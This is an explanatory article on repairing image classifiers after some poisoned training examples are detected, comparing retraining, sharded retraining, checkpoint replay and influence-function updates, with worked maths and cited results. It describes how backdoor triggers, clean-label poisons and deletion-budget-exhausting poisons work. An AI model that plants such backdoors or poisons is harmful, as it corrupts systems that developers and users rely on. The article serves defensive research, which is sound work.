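# Removing the Effect of Detected Training-Data Poisons: Retraining or Corrective Unlearning

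## What can a developer do once training examples are flagged as poisoned?

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Developers are exposed to it because they scrape web pages, accept uploads from users and pay outside annotators for labels, and nobody can inspect every item. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of companies in which practitioners ranked poisoning as the most serious attack on machine-learning systems. Sometimes a developer learns of the poisoning only after the model is in service, and then has to repair the model. Machine unlearning means removing the effect of particular training examples from a finished model.

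In a simple example, a developer has trained an image classifier on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, the same size as the standard research dataset CIFAR-10. Before training, an attacker stamped a tiny white patch into the corner of 500 pictures and changed their labels to "airplane". Each of the 500 is a poison, which is a training example that someone altered or planted so that a model trained on it misbehaves. The model learns to classify normally from the other 49,500 pictures, but it also learns from the poisons to answer "airplane" whenever the patch is present. This learned misbehaviour is called a backdoor, and the patch is its trigger.

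An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor, because the test pictures don't contain the patch. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* with a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1%.

Now suppose the developer gets a tip-off and inspects 10,000 random training pictures. The developer should find about 100 of the 500 poisons. Those 100 pictures are the flagged set, and the remaining 49,900 are the retain set, which still contains 400 undetected poisons. The discovery rate, r, is the fraction of all poisons that the developer has found, which here is 0.2.

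### Three ways to repair the model

The simplest remedy is to delete the flagged examples and retrain the model from a new random initialization. This is called exact unlearning because the new model is trained without any of the flagged data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that this works because no training procedure that uses only the remaining data can produce a model with information specific to the deleted data. Retraining requires a second training run, which may be impractical for a large model. A developer who planned for deletions can sometimes rerun only part of the training, which is also exact unlearning.

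An influence-based update adjusts the existing parameters by a calculated amount instead of retraining the model. An influence function estimates how the trained parameters, or a single prediction, would change if one training example had slightly less weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this tool from robust statistics to modern machine learning. The estimate combines the example's gradient, which gives the direction in which that example pulls the parameters, with the curvature of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss on the other examples rises as the parameters move. The developer adds up the estimates for the flagged examples and updates the parameters once. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) developed such a one-step update for linear classifiers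 and bounded the remaining error. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to correcting groups of features or labels, so a developer could fix a wrong label and keep the example.

The remaining option is to apply an unlearning method that trains the model further or edits its weights. This is approximate unlearning, a name for any change to a trained model that imitates or replaces retraining at lower cost. (Strictly, an influence-based update belongs under it too.) Five methods recur in the experiments:

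- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone and relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what later training does not reinforce.
- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the flagged set, raising the model's error there.
- Scrub alternates between moving the model's outputs away from the original model's on the flagged set and moving them back towards the original's on the retain set.
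- Bad Teacher trains the model to copy a randomly initialised network on the flagged set and the original model everywhere else.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, involves no further training. It measures how much each parameter matters to the flagged set compared with the rest of the data, and shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately.

Fine-tuning, Scrub and Bad Teacher all train on the retain set. In the example, that means training on 400 undiscovered poisons.

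### The formal problem

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave this situation its name and a precise statement. Let S be the training set and M the subset that the attacker manipulated. The developer has flagged a subset F of M, so the discovery rate is

r = |F| / |M|.

A repair method receives S, F and the trained model, but not M, and returns a new model f. Corrective unlearning means removing the harmful effect of all of M when the developer may have identified only F.

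Success needs two measures, because a method could remove a backdoor by wrecking the model. Let D be the set of inputs on which the manipulation does its harm. For the patch attack, D contains every picture that bears the patch, including pictures nobody has taken yet. With x an input and y its true label:

corrected accuracy = P( f(x) = y, given that x is in D )

retain accuracy = P( f(x) = y, given that x is not in D )

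Corrected accuracy should rise after the repair. Retain accuracy should at least not fall.

Many papers report attack success rate instead of corrected accuracy, meaning how often the poisoned behaviour occurs on the inputs the attacker targets. This rate can fall without the model's answers becoming correct. If the repaired model labels a patched dog "cat" when the attacker wanted a different wrong label, the attack has failed, but the mistake shows up only in corrected accuracy. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) use "healing" for the stricter goal of restoring the right label.

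Goel and colleagues compare each method with a model retrained without any of M. They ask how large r must be before the method reaches some fraction, say 90%, of that model's corrected accuracy. A good method does so at a small r. They also assume that F is a uniform random sample of M, as it would be if the developer audited a random slice of the data.

The split between D and everything else suits a patch attack better than some other attacks. If an attacker wants to lower accuracy on all inputs, D is the entire input space, so there are no inputs left on which to measure retain accuracy. D is tiny when an attacker targets one secret image, and the developer may not know where it is. Goel and colleagues acknowledge both cases and say that the objectives would need adapting to them.

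### Why forgetting for privacy is a different task

Most unlearning methods were developed in response to privacy law. Under rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their data, which raises the question of whether a model trained on that data must change too. The request specifies all the records to be forgotten, so the ideal outcome is easy to state: a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained without those records.

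Guo and colleagues put that ideal into a formula. Training involves randomness, so both the retrained model and the unlearned model have a probability distribution over possible parameter settings. For every set T of possible models, certified removal requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε,

with ε a small number. Retraining from scratch satisfies this with ε equal to zero. Everything else is an attempt to get close for less money, which makes privacy unlearning at bottom a computational problem.

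With poisons, matching the retrained model is the right standard only if r is 1. Below that, the retain set contains the missed poisons, so a model that perfectly imitates the retrained one may also have a backdoor. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) builds its method for removing triggers around this difference, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also rejects the naively retrained model as the gold standard in the corrective setting. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the unlearning algorithm every poison, and in that case the privacy and corrective standards are the same.

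When only some of the poisons have been found, there is a statistical problem as well as a computational one, because the method has to generalise from the poisons in F to those nobody has flagged. Goel and colleagues doubt that a developer could get around this by training a detector on F, then finding and deleting the rest of M. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, an attacker may have made the manipulation hard to see, and the flagged set may hold a few hundred examples or fewer. Results in learning theory suggest that the search can be impossible under these conditions, though it should be easy when the manipulation is obvious and the flagged set is large.

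Removing poisons also differs from forgetting private records in two ways that help the developer. Private records are usually correct, so forgetting them tends to reduce accuracy, whereas removing poisons should improve it on the affected inputs. The repair also doesn't need to hide that a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is non-zero only if a certain record was in the training data. An update that leaves this weight tiny but not zero fails to protect privacy, because the weight still reveals that the record was there. If the record was a poison, the same update is sufficient as long as the tiny weight changes no prediction.

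### The corruptions that researchers use as tests

Five kinds of corruption appear repeatedly in the experiments.

- The BadNet patch is the attack from the opening example: in the version that Goel and colleagues use, about 0.3% of the pixels (some three pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture) turn white at the bottom right, and the label changes to the attacker's class. The trained model then assigns that class to pictures carrying the patch.
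- The frequency trigger comes from Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, who noticed that existing triggers leave abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes which a simple detector can catch, and designed a smooth trigger without them. The attacker spreads this faint pattern over the whole picture and changes the label, so the backdoor works like the patch but the poisons are harder to spot.
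- In Witches' Brew, Geiping and colleagues leave every label correct and make nearly invisible pixel changes, chosen so that the poisons' combined gradient points the same way as the gradient that would teach the model one particular wrong answer. The trained model misclassifies a single test image, which the attacker selected beforehand and never alters, so there is no trigger to look for.
- Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower accuracy on the test set as a whole. In the Gradient Canceling attack, which Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, refined, the attacker picks a bad set of parameters and crafts poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that point, so that training can come to rest there.
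- Interclass confusion, which Goel and colleagues devised in 2022 as a test for unlearning, swaps labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, and leaves the pictures alone. The model then mixes up the two classes, and the same damage can arise with no attacker at all when annotators misread their instructions.

These corruptions differ in what Schoepf and colleagues call statistical regularity, the degree to which corrupted examples share a pattern that a model can learn from a few of them and apply to the rest. Patched pictures have high regularity because they all show the same mark and carry the same false label. Interclass confusion has medium regularity, and random mislabelling has low regularity because the wrong labels are unrelated to each other. Regularity affects how much harm a missed example can do. A model can learn the whole rule from a few patched pictures left in the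 retain set, while a randomly mislabelled frog mostly damages the prediction for that frog.

### Missed poisons and false alarms

A flagged set can miss poisons, which lowers r, and it can include clean examples, which lowers precision, the fraction of the flagged set that is really poisoned. If the developer in the opening example flags 100 pictures and 80 of them are poisons, precision is 0.8 and r is 80 out of 500, or 0.16. The 420 missed poisons stay in the retain set. The 20 clean pictures flagged by mistake do more harm under gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from their correct answers, than under retraining, which only leaves them out.

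In their formal problem, Goel and colleagues define the flagged set F as a subset of the poisoned set M, so precision is always 1, and they leave false alarms for later work. That is reasonable for a careful human audit, but automatic detectors are much less precise. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) hid 500 poisons with a frequency trigger among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and ran several detectors. One that clusters the network's internal activations found 99.1% of the poisons at a precision of 2.2%, which means it flagged more than 22,000 pictures, nearly half the dataset. Another, which looks for frequency artefacts, flagged roughly 4,000 pictures but found only about 16 of the poisons (3.2%). Li and colleagues' own method, which tracks how influence scores change as they alter a misclassified test picture, found all 500, but about 87% of the pictures it flagged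 were clean.

A detector returns the poisons that score highest on its own criterion rather than a random sample, so two flagged sets with the same r can contain quite different examples.

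## What does deleting the flagged examples and retraining achieve?

The obvious way to handle flagged examples is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets the strictest form of the privacy standard, which requires the unlearned model to have exactly the same distribution over possible parameter settings as a model trained without the deleted examples. Retraining meets this standard automatically.

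If the flagged set contains every poison, deleting it and retraining removes their effect completely. Schoepf and Foster scored repairs by the share of "poison healed", which is the repaired model's corrected accuracy as a percentage of what a model retrained without any poisons achieves. With every poison flagged, retraining scored 99.99%, which was expected because the score is defined relative to retraining. Unrepaired models still scored 18.24%, partly because some of the patched pictures do belong to the attacker's class. Retraining also raised accuracy on clean pictures by 0.19 percentage points.

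The guarantee covers only the examples that the developer deletes. In the opening example, the 400 missed poisons make up 0.8% of the data for the second training run, down from 1% in the first, so the developer has more or less repeated the attack on a smaller scale.

Bourtoule and colleagues left poisoning out of their study because they considered their guarantee far stricter than repairing a poisoned model requires. That is true for the flagged examples, since a slight remaining effect from a deleted poison would do no harm. But the guarantee does not help with poisons that detection missed.

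### Retraining at different discovery rates

Goel and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying r and holding everything else fixed. They trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 and a much larger one, WideResNet-28x10, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes. They attacked each dataset in two ways:

- For the backdoor, they stamped the BadNet patch on 1% of the training pictures (500 of them) and relabelled those pictures as class zero, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane".
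- For interclass confusion, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and of half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100. This affects 1% of CIFAR-100 but 10% of CIFAR-10, where they needed the larger dose to see clear effects.

They then flagged a random tenth of the manipulated pictures, deleted them, retrained with the original settings and measured accuracy on unseen test pictures. They repeated this for two tenths, three tenths and so on, up to all of them (r = 1), with three random seeds each time.

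Retraining brought no improvement against the patch attack until the developer had found about 80% of the poisons. Corrected accuracy against interclass confusion improved steadily as r rose. Goel and colleagues also ran the patch attack, but not interclass confusion, on PCam, a dataset of lymph-node tissue scans in which the model has to decide whether cancer has spread. They used the larger network and again poisoned 1% of the data. Retraining performed poorly there too until the flagged set held most of the poisons. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the patch backdoor at r = 0.1 in the same benchmark, so removal is possible even when the developer has found few of the poisons.

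Most of the retrained models in the patch experiment still had a working backdoor, but a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong. Averaged over all ten discovery rates, retraining changed retain accuracy by +0.75 points on CIFAR-10 and +0.23 on CIFAR-100 after the patch attack, and by +0.44 and −0.01 after interclass confusion.

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the patch on 0.2% and 2% of the training pictures and found the same trends as at 1%. They state the 80% figure for the 1% and 2% attacks and describe the 0.2% attack as consistent with them. The retrained models were more accurate on the poisoned training pictures than on unseen patched pictures, but accuracy followed the same pattern.

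The results for interclass confusion depended more on how much of the training data was mislabelled. At medium amounts (0.5% of CIFAR-100 and 5% of CIFAR-10), the trend was similar but less clear. At the smallest amounts, the attack barely affected unseen pictures, so there was little to repair, but the models still gave wrong answers on the mislabelled training pictures. A test set can therefore fail to reveal a small labelling error that the model has learned.

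The 80% figure comes from tests of one kind of trigger, with r varied in steps of 0.1. The test conditions also favored the developer, because the flagged set was a random sample of the poisons and contained no clean pictures. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* turns the figure into a general rule that existing methods degrade rapidly once r falls below 0.8. That is too broad even for the original benchmark, where results for interclass confusion show no such sharp drop.

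Schoepf and Foster reran the patch benchmark and found that retraining healed 40.68% of the poison on average across ten discovery rates, three poison sizes and both CIFAR datasets. That average includes the runs at r = 1, where retraining healed nearly all of it. Over the other nine discovery rates, the average is about 34%, compared with 18.24% for doing nothing. When the developer had found just one poison, retraining healed 19.49%.

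They also tested a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on two more datasets, ImageNet (about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes) and Imagenette (an easy ten-class subset of it). Besides the fixed patch, they used a faint sine wave laid over the whole picture and a patch placed in a randomly chosen corner. To save time, they fine-tuned an already trained network on the poisoned data. Each test used 100, 500 or 1,000 poisons.

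| Dataset and trigger | Poison healed with no repair | Poison healed by retraining (average over r = 0.1 to 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fixed patch | 18.24% | 40.68% |
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.64% | 25.82% |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 14.25% | 26.15% |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 56.33% | 65.43% |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 11.02% | 39.80% |
| ImageNet, sine wave | 43.93% | 65.11% |
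| ImageNet, moving patch | 53.81% | 70.60% |

The high starting values in some rows mean that the attack did not fully succeed, so there was less to heal. Retraining does worst on the Imagenette patch. If it healed everything at r = 1, as it did on CIFAR, then the results at the other nine discovery rates average less than 18%, only about five points better than leaving the model alone. Results also vary widely within each row. For the patch on ImageNet, the standard deviation is 43 points, larger than the average, as one would expect if retraining mostly either works or fails.

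### Why backdoors fail suddenly and label errors gradually

Schoepf and colleagues explain the contrast by statistical regularity. They suggest measuring it with a consistency score. For a corrupted example with input x and false label y, the score is roughly

C(x, y) = average of P( f(x) = y ),

where f is a model whose training data included some of the other corrupted examples but not this one, and the average runs over different numbers and random choices of those others. For a patched dog labelled "airplane" the score is high, because a model that has seen other patched pictures will also call this one an airplane. For a frog that someone randomly mislabelled "truck" it is close to zero, because no other error in the dataset suggests that this frog is a truck.

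The developer can also use the score to predict what a missed example will do after retraining. Because the model can relearn the whole trigger rule from a few leftover patched pictures, deleting more poisons makes no visible difference until too few remain, and then the backdoor disappears quite suddenly. Random mislabels share no rule, so each deletion repairs about one error, and corrected accuracy on the corrupted training pictures rises roughly in proportion to r.

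Interclass confusion lies in between, and simple arithmetic on Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment helps to show why it fades gradually. The attack mislabels 2,500 of the 5,000 cats as dogs. Before the repair, then, half of all cats have the wrong label and the labels give the model no reason to prefer one answer over the other. After the developer deletes a fraction r of the errors, the share of the remaining cats with the wrong label is

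(1 − r) / (2 − r).

The share of wrong labels is 47% at r = 0.1, 33% at r = 0.5 and 17% at r = 0.8. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones from the first deletion, and their majority grows as more wrong ones are deleted. By contrast, every patched picture in the training set is labelled "airplane", whether 400 or 40 of them remain. Deletion reduces the number of examples that support the attacker's rule, but the retain set never contains one that contradicts it.

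Schoepf and colleagues tested the explanation by adding random mislabelling to the two corruptions from the earlier benchmark. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in each of the three ways, again varied r from 0.1 to 1.0, and measured accuracy on the corrupted training pictures against their true labels. Accuracy on test pictures would be of little use, because random mislabelling hardly affects it. As r fell, retraining's performance dropped more sharply and by larger amounts for corruptions with higher regularity. Averaged across the three corruptions and ten discovery rates, retraining the full-size network gave a corrected accuracy of 44%, compared with 15% without repair.

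Network size also matters. With half the capacity, the figures were 54% after retraining and 35% without repair, because a smaller network has less room to memorise individual wrong labels. Lower capacity doesn't help against a trigger, which the network learns like any other visual concept. In another experiment, on Imagenette with only 100 corrupted pictures, retraining averaged 66%. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the smaller gap between methods to there being fewer corrupted pictures left after deletion, so that the trigger comes back only at lower discovery rates.

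The benefit of deleting and retraining therefore depends on the type of attack. If the flagged examples look like scattered annotation mistakes, it is worth doing whatever fraction r of them has been found, and the benefit is roughly proportional to the effort. If the flagged examples share a trigger, deleting and retraining may achieve nothing even when half of the poisoned examples have been found.

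### The cost of retraining

Retraining research-sized models is quick. Goel and colleagues needed 50 minutes on average with a single consumer graphics card, compared with 10.5 minutes for fine-tuning and under 2 minutes for Selective Synaptic Dampening. On a newer card, Schoepf and Foster retrained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 in 141 seconds. Saving two minutes would not justify a worse repair. The cost of retraining becomes decisive when the original training run was very expensive, and the developer also has to decide what to do with the poisoned model customers are using in the meantime.

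When retraining, the developer reuses the original settings and has nothing new to tune, a practical advantage that these timings leave out. Methods such as Scrub and Selective Synaptic Dampening have extra settings. At every data point, Goel and colleagues tried eight values of one setting for Scrub and 50 combinations of two settings for Selective Synaptic Dampening. Choosing among these options is hard when nobody knows what the missed poisons look like.

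Missed poisons also change how long an alternative to retraining can reasonably take. In privacy unlearning, retraining gives a perfect result, so any slower method is pointless. Schoepf and Foster point out that this time limit doesn't apply when poisons remain in the retain set. A method that took twice as long as retraining would still be worth running if it removed the backdoor.

### Retraining only part of the model

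Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to make exact unlearning cheaper, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer has to set it up before the first training run:

1. Split the training data at random into separate shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the parameters before each new slice.
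4. To classify a new input, let all the models vote.

When an example must be deleted, only the model whose shard contains it needs retraining, and that model can restart from the copy saved before the example's slice was added. cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post by SISA's developers, describes a million data points split into ten shards, where deleting one point means retraining on 99,999 points instead of 999,999.

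Poisons rarely come one at a time, though. Suppose the developer in the opening example had split the 50,000 pictures into 20 shards. Any one flagged picture misses a given shard with probability 0.95. All 100 flagged pictures miss it with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so the expected number of untouched shards is

20 × 0.95^100 ≈ 0.12.

In roughly eight cases out of nine, the developer would have to retrain all 20 models. Bourtoule and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of examples to retrain on. With N training examples, S shards and K deletions handled together, it is

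N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

For N = 50,000 and S = 20 this works out as follows.

| Flagged pictures | Expected untouched shards (of 20) | Expected pictures to retrain on | Pictures in a full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2,499 | 49,999 |
| 10 | 12 | 20,053 | 49,990 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 47,636 | 49,940 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 49,604 | 49,900 |

Bourtoule and colleagues got their best results with 20 shards of 50 slices each: a 4.63-fold speed-up on a dataset of shopping records and a 2.45-fold speed-up on pictures of house numbers. Those tests involved deleting 8 and 18 examples respectively, or 0.003% of each dataset. Their rule of thumb is that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletions per shard, which means fewer than 60 in total with 20 shards. The attacks in Goel and colleagues' main experiments affected at least 1% of the dataset.

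More shards would help, but each model would then have less to learn from. For 100 random deletions to leave half the shards untouched, the developer would need about 145 shards, each with some 345 pictures, or 34 per class. Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than 5 percentage points beyond 20 shards, even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, 20 shards gave a 1.36-fold speed-up, but the right label was among the model's five best guesses 19 percentage points less often. Starting from a network already trained on public data reduces the loss of accuracy. With ten shards and such a network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 4 points.

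Slicing requires extra storage but does not reduce accuracy, and it saves only a modest amount of retraining. For a single deletion, it speeds up the retraining of a shard by at most 1.5 times on average. With several deletions in one shard, the developer has to restart from the earliest one. In the example, each shard contains about five flagged pictures, and the earliest of five random positions lies on average a sixth of the way through the slices. The first slices also take the least work to train on, so restarting there saves only about 5% of the work.

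### Restarting from a checkpoint

A developer who trained one ordinary model can try something similar with checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that most training programs save at intervals. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint saved before the model saw any flagged example, and continues training from there without the flagged set.

In typical image training, resuming from a checkpoint that predates the first poison saves no computation. Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs pass over the whole dataset about 41 times, so the model sees every poison during the first pass. With 100 flagged pictures in random order, the first comes up after about 500 pictures on average, and each training step in these runs processes 512. The only checkpoint from before the first poison is therefore likely to be the random initialization.

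It is easier to avoid a full retraining run when the model sees each deleted example late and only once or a few times. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that removes examples from language models exactly. During training, it keeps a compact log of what went into each small batch and in which order. To delete examples, the developer loads an earlier checkpoint and replays the rest of the run with those examples blanked out. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the replayed run matched a reference run without the examples bit for bit, including the internal state of the optimizer. The match requires the same software environment on a single graphics processor, and the developer has to start the log before training begins. If the deleted examples are few and come late in the run, the developer can skip much of the computation, but if they are numerous and scattered at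 random, the developer has to replay almost the whole run.

Neither shortcut removes the effect of missed poisons. Both are meant to produce the same model as full retraining under the same training scheme, only sooner. Goel and colleagues list SISA among the methods that perpetuate the damage when r is below 1. In the 20-shard example, the 400 missed poisons average about 20 per shard, so each retrained model still learns from data that is 0.8% poisoned. Shards without a flagged example keep their old models, which may also have learned from undetected poisons.

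Restarting from an earlier checkpoint has the same weakness, because missed poisons can still affect the model. The developer can pick a checkpoint from before the first flagged poison, but a missed one may have come earlier. If the flagged set is a random fraction r of the poisons, it includes the earliest one with probability r. At r = 0.2, there is an 80% chance that a missed poison came before the first flagged one. Even if the checkpoint predates every poison, the replay includes all the missed ones.

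Both shortcuts become much more useful if the developer knows where the poisons came from. Bourtoule and colleagues showed that grouping the examples most likely to need deletion into a few shards reduces retraining. In a simulation where users from three countries requested deletion at different rates, this grouping lowered accuracy by about one point. A developer could group data by source in the same way, with anonymous uploads in one shard and licensed data in the others. An attacker who can only reach the uploads would then influence one vote out of 20. Or the developer could add the least trusted source last and save a checkpoint just before it. If poisons turn up in that source, returning to the checkpoint removes all of them, including those nobody has identified, but also loses the source's clean examples.

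## Can an influence-based update subtract the flagged examples?

An influence-based update starts from the trained model and estimates the parameters that retraining without the flagged examples would produce. The estimate is exact for some simple models but can be far off for deep networks.

### Deriving the update

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i when the parameters are θ. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over all n examples,

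(1/n) × Σ ℓᵢ(θ).

At the minimum, no small change to the parameters lowers the average loss, so the gradients of the individual examples sum to zero. A poison may have a large gradient, but the gradients of the other examples add up to an equal and opposite one.

Koh and Liang ask how the minimum moves if one example counts slightly less, and the same reasoning works for the whole flagged set. Reduce the weight of every flagged example from 1 to 1 − w, and call the resulting move Δ. Three quantities determine it:

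- g is the sum of the flagged examples' gradients at θ̂.
- H is the Hessian of the total loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move.
- H_F is the flagged examples' share of H.

For a small move, the gradients balance again when

(H − w H_F) Δ = w g.

If w is tiny, so is Δ, and the term w H_F Δ is negligible. Dropping it gives Δ = w H⁻¹g. Deleting an example means w = 1, which is not tiny, but the influence update extrapolates to it anyway:

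influence update = θ̂ + H⁻¹g.

(Koh and Liang use the average Hessian and a factor of 1/n, which comes to the same thing.)

Guo and colleagues keep the term. At w = 1, H − H_F is simply the Hessian of the retain set, so

Newton update = θ̂ + (H − H_F)⁻¹g.

The Newton update is named after Newton's method, which minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to it and moving to the quadratic's minimum. Both updates resemble a step of gradient ascent on the flagged set, except that the curvature adjusts the length and direction of the step. Because the two sets' gradients cancel at θ̂, the Newton update is also a descent step on the retain set, and it approximates the model that retraining would produce.

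### A worked example

Suppose a developer estimates an average from 100 measurements. Ninety-five are 0 and five are poisons with the value 10, so the estimate is 0.5 when it should be 0. The mean minimises the squared loss ½(θ − x)² summed over the measurements, so both formulas apply. Each measurement has gradient θ − x and curvature 1.

1. At θ̂ = 0.5, each poison has gradient 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, so g = −47.5.
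2. The influence update divides by the curvature of all 100 measurements and gives 0.5 − 47.5/100 = 0.025.
3. The Newton update divides by the curvature of the 95 remaining ones and gives 0.5 − 47.5/95 = 0.

The influence update doesn't remove all the distortion because its curvature term still includes the measurements being removed. In this example it leaves 5% of the distortion, the same as the poisoned share of the data. The two percentages always match for a mean, so the update would leave 1% of the distortion if 1% of the data were poisoned, and 40% if 40% were.

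The result changes much more if the developer has missed some poisons.

| Poisons flagged | r | After the influence update | After the Newton update or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.215 | 20/97 ≈ 0.206 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 40/99 ≈ 0.404 |

With three poisons flagged, exact removal still leaves an error of 0.206, and the cruder formula adds only 0.009. A more accurate formula therefore cannot make up for a low discovery rate. Estimating a mean is also an easy case, because the error shrinks steadily as r rises. Against a patch backdoor, even an update that matched retraining perfectly would fail at the same discovery rates as retraining.

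### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

A developer who can tell what a flagged example should have been may prefer to correct it. Warnecke and colleagues derive two updates for this. Let g̃ be the summed gradients of the corrected versions at the same parameters θ̂. Then

second-order update = θ̂ − H⁻¹(g̃ − g),

first-order update = θ̂ − τ(g̃ − g).

The second-order update is the influence update with the corrected examples added back. If there are no corrected versions, g̃ is zero and the two updates are identical. The first-order update replaces the curvature with a single step size, τ. It needs only the flagged examples and their corrections, so it works even if the developer no longer has the rest of the training data. But the developer has to choose τ by trying different values and measuring how well each one repairs the model.

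In the mean example, changing the five tens to zeros makes g̃ = 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The second-order update gives 0.5 − (2.5 + 47.5)/100 = 0, which is exact because the number of measurements, and therefore the curvature, doesn't change.

Correcting the flagged examples suits poisons with false labels. If a picture of a dog with the attacker's patch is labelled "airplane", a person can easily relabel it "dog". The corrected picture then gives the model evidence against the attacker's rule that the patch means "airplane", which deleting the picture would not. Correction helps little against Witches' Brew, because the labels are already right and the developer would have to recover the original pixels.

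### What certified removal guarantees

Guo and colleagues wanted a proof that the updated model is practically indistinguishable from a retrained one. For linear models with a regularised convex loss (a loss with a single minimum), they measure the remaining error by the gradient of the retain set's loss after the update. This leftover gradient is zero only at the retrained parameters. If the developer removes m examples in one batch, its size is at most

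4γC²m² / (λ²(n − m)),

where C limits the gradient of any single example, λ is the strength of the regularisation, and γ limits how fast the curvature changes. For squared loss the curvature never changes, so γ is zero and the update is exact. Otherwise, removing twice as many examples roughly quadruples the bound. Removing them one at a time and recalculating the curvature after each makes the bound grow only in proportion to m, at the price of m separate calculations.

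Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during the original training so that the leftover gradient doesn't reveal anything about a deleted record. The amount of noise sets an error budget. Each removal uses some of it, and when it runs out the developer must retrain from scratch. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a later variant that takes one Newton step and then adds the noise directly to the parameters.

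An influence-based update can be much faster than retraining. Guo and colleagues tested one on a scene classifier with a million training pictures. A network trained on public data extracted the features, and only the linear classifier on top needed repair. Removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. The model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, though the noise and regularisation that made this possible lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A developer repairing a poisoned model has no private record to hide, so they can leave out the noise.

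### How poisons can exhaust the error budget

The retraining rule gives attackers a new target. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) presents poisons that increase the computation needed for deletion without affecting the model's accuracy. The error bound grows with the size of the parameter update, so removing an example with unusually strong influence on the parameters uses more of the budget. The attacker contributes examples slightly altered to have this influence and later requests their deletion. A few such requests exceed the budget, and the developer has to retrain.

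On a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the developer could process 132 deletions of ordinary examples before retraining, but only about eight deletions of poisoned examples. Accuracy was 95.4% in both cases. Across four datasets of images and motion-sensor readings, poisoning reduced the number of deletions between retrainings by between 67% and 94%.

Marchant and colleagues discuss several defences, each with a drawback. Stronger regularisation or more noise makes the model less sensitive to single examples but tends to reduce accuracy. Filtering out the most influential examples would also discard some clean ones, because unusual but genuine data is also influential. An algorithm that never retrains avoids the attack but may not keep its guarantee indefinitely.

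The attack is a bigger problem for privacy than for repair, because a developer who only wants to remove a backdoor can still apply the update after the budget runs out and test the result. The budget also runs out earlier than the true error requires, since Guo and colleagues found that even their tightest bound was far above that error. But a large bound can also mean that the curvature may have changed over the course of the update, in which case the resulting parameters may be wrong.

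### How much the influence update underestimates

Koh and Liang checked their influence formula on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They removed single training examples, retrained, and found that the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones. A developer with a flagged set needs to remove many examples at once, which is harder.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from linear classifiers of images, emails and sounds. The influence update typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the Newton update was close to the actual effect. A repair that underestimates the effect of removing the poison leaves part of the poison's effect in the model. The underestimate was small when training examples greatly outnumbered parameters or when regularisation was strong, and it grew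 as the number of examples fell towards the number of parameters.

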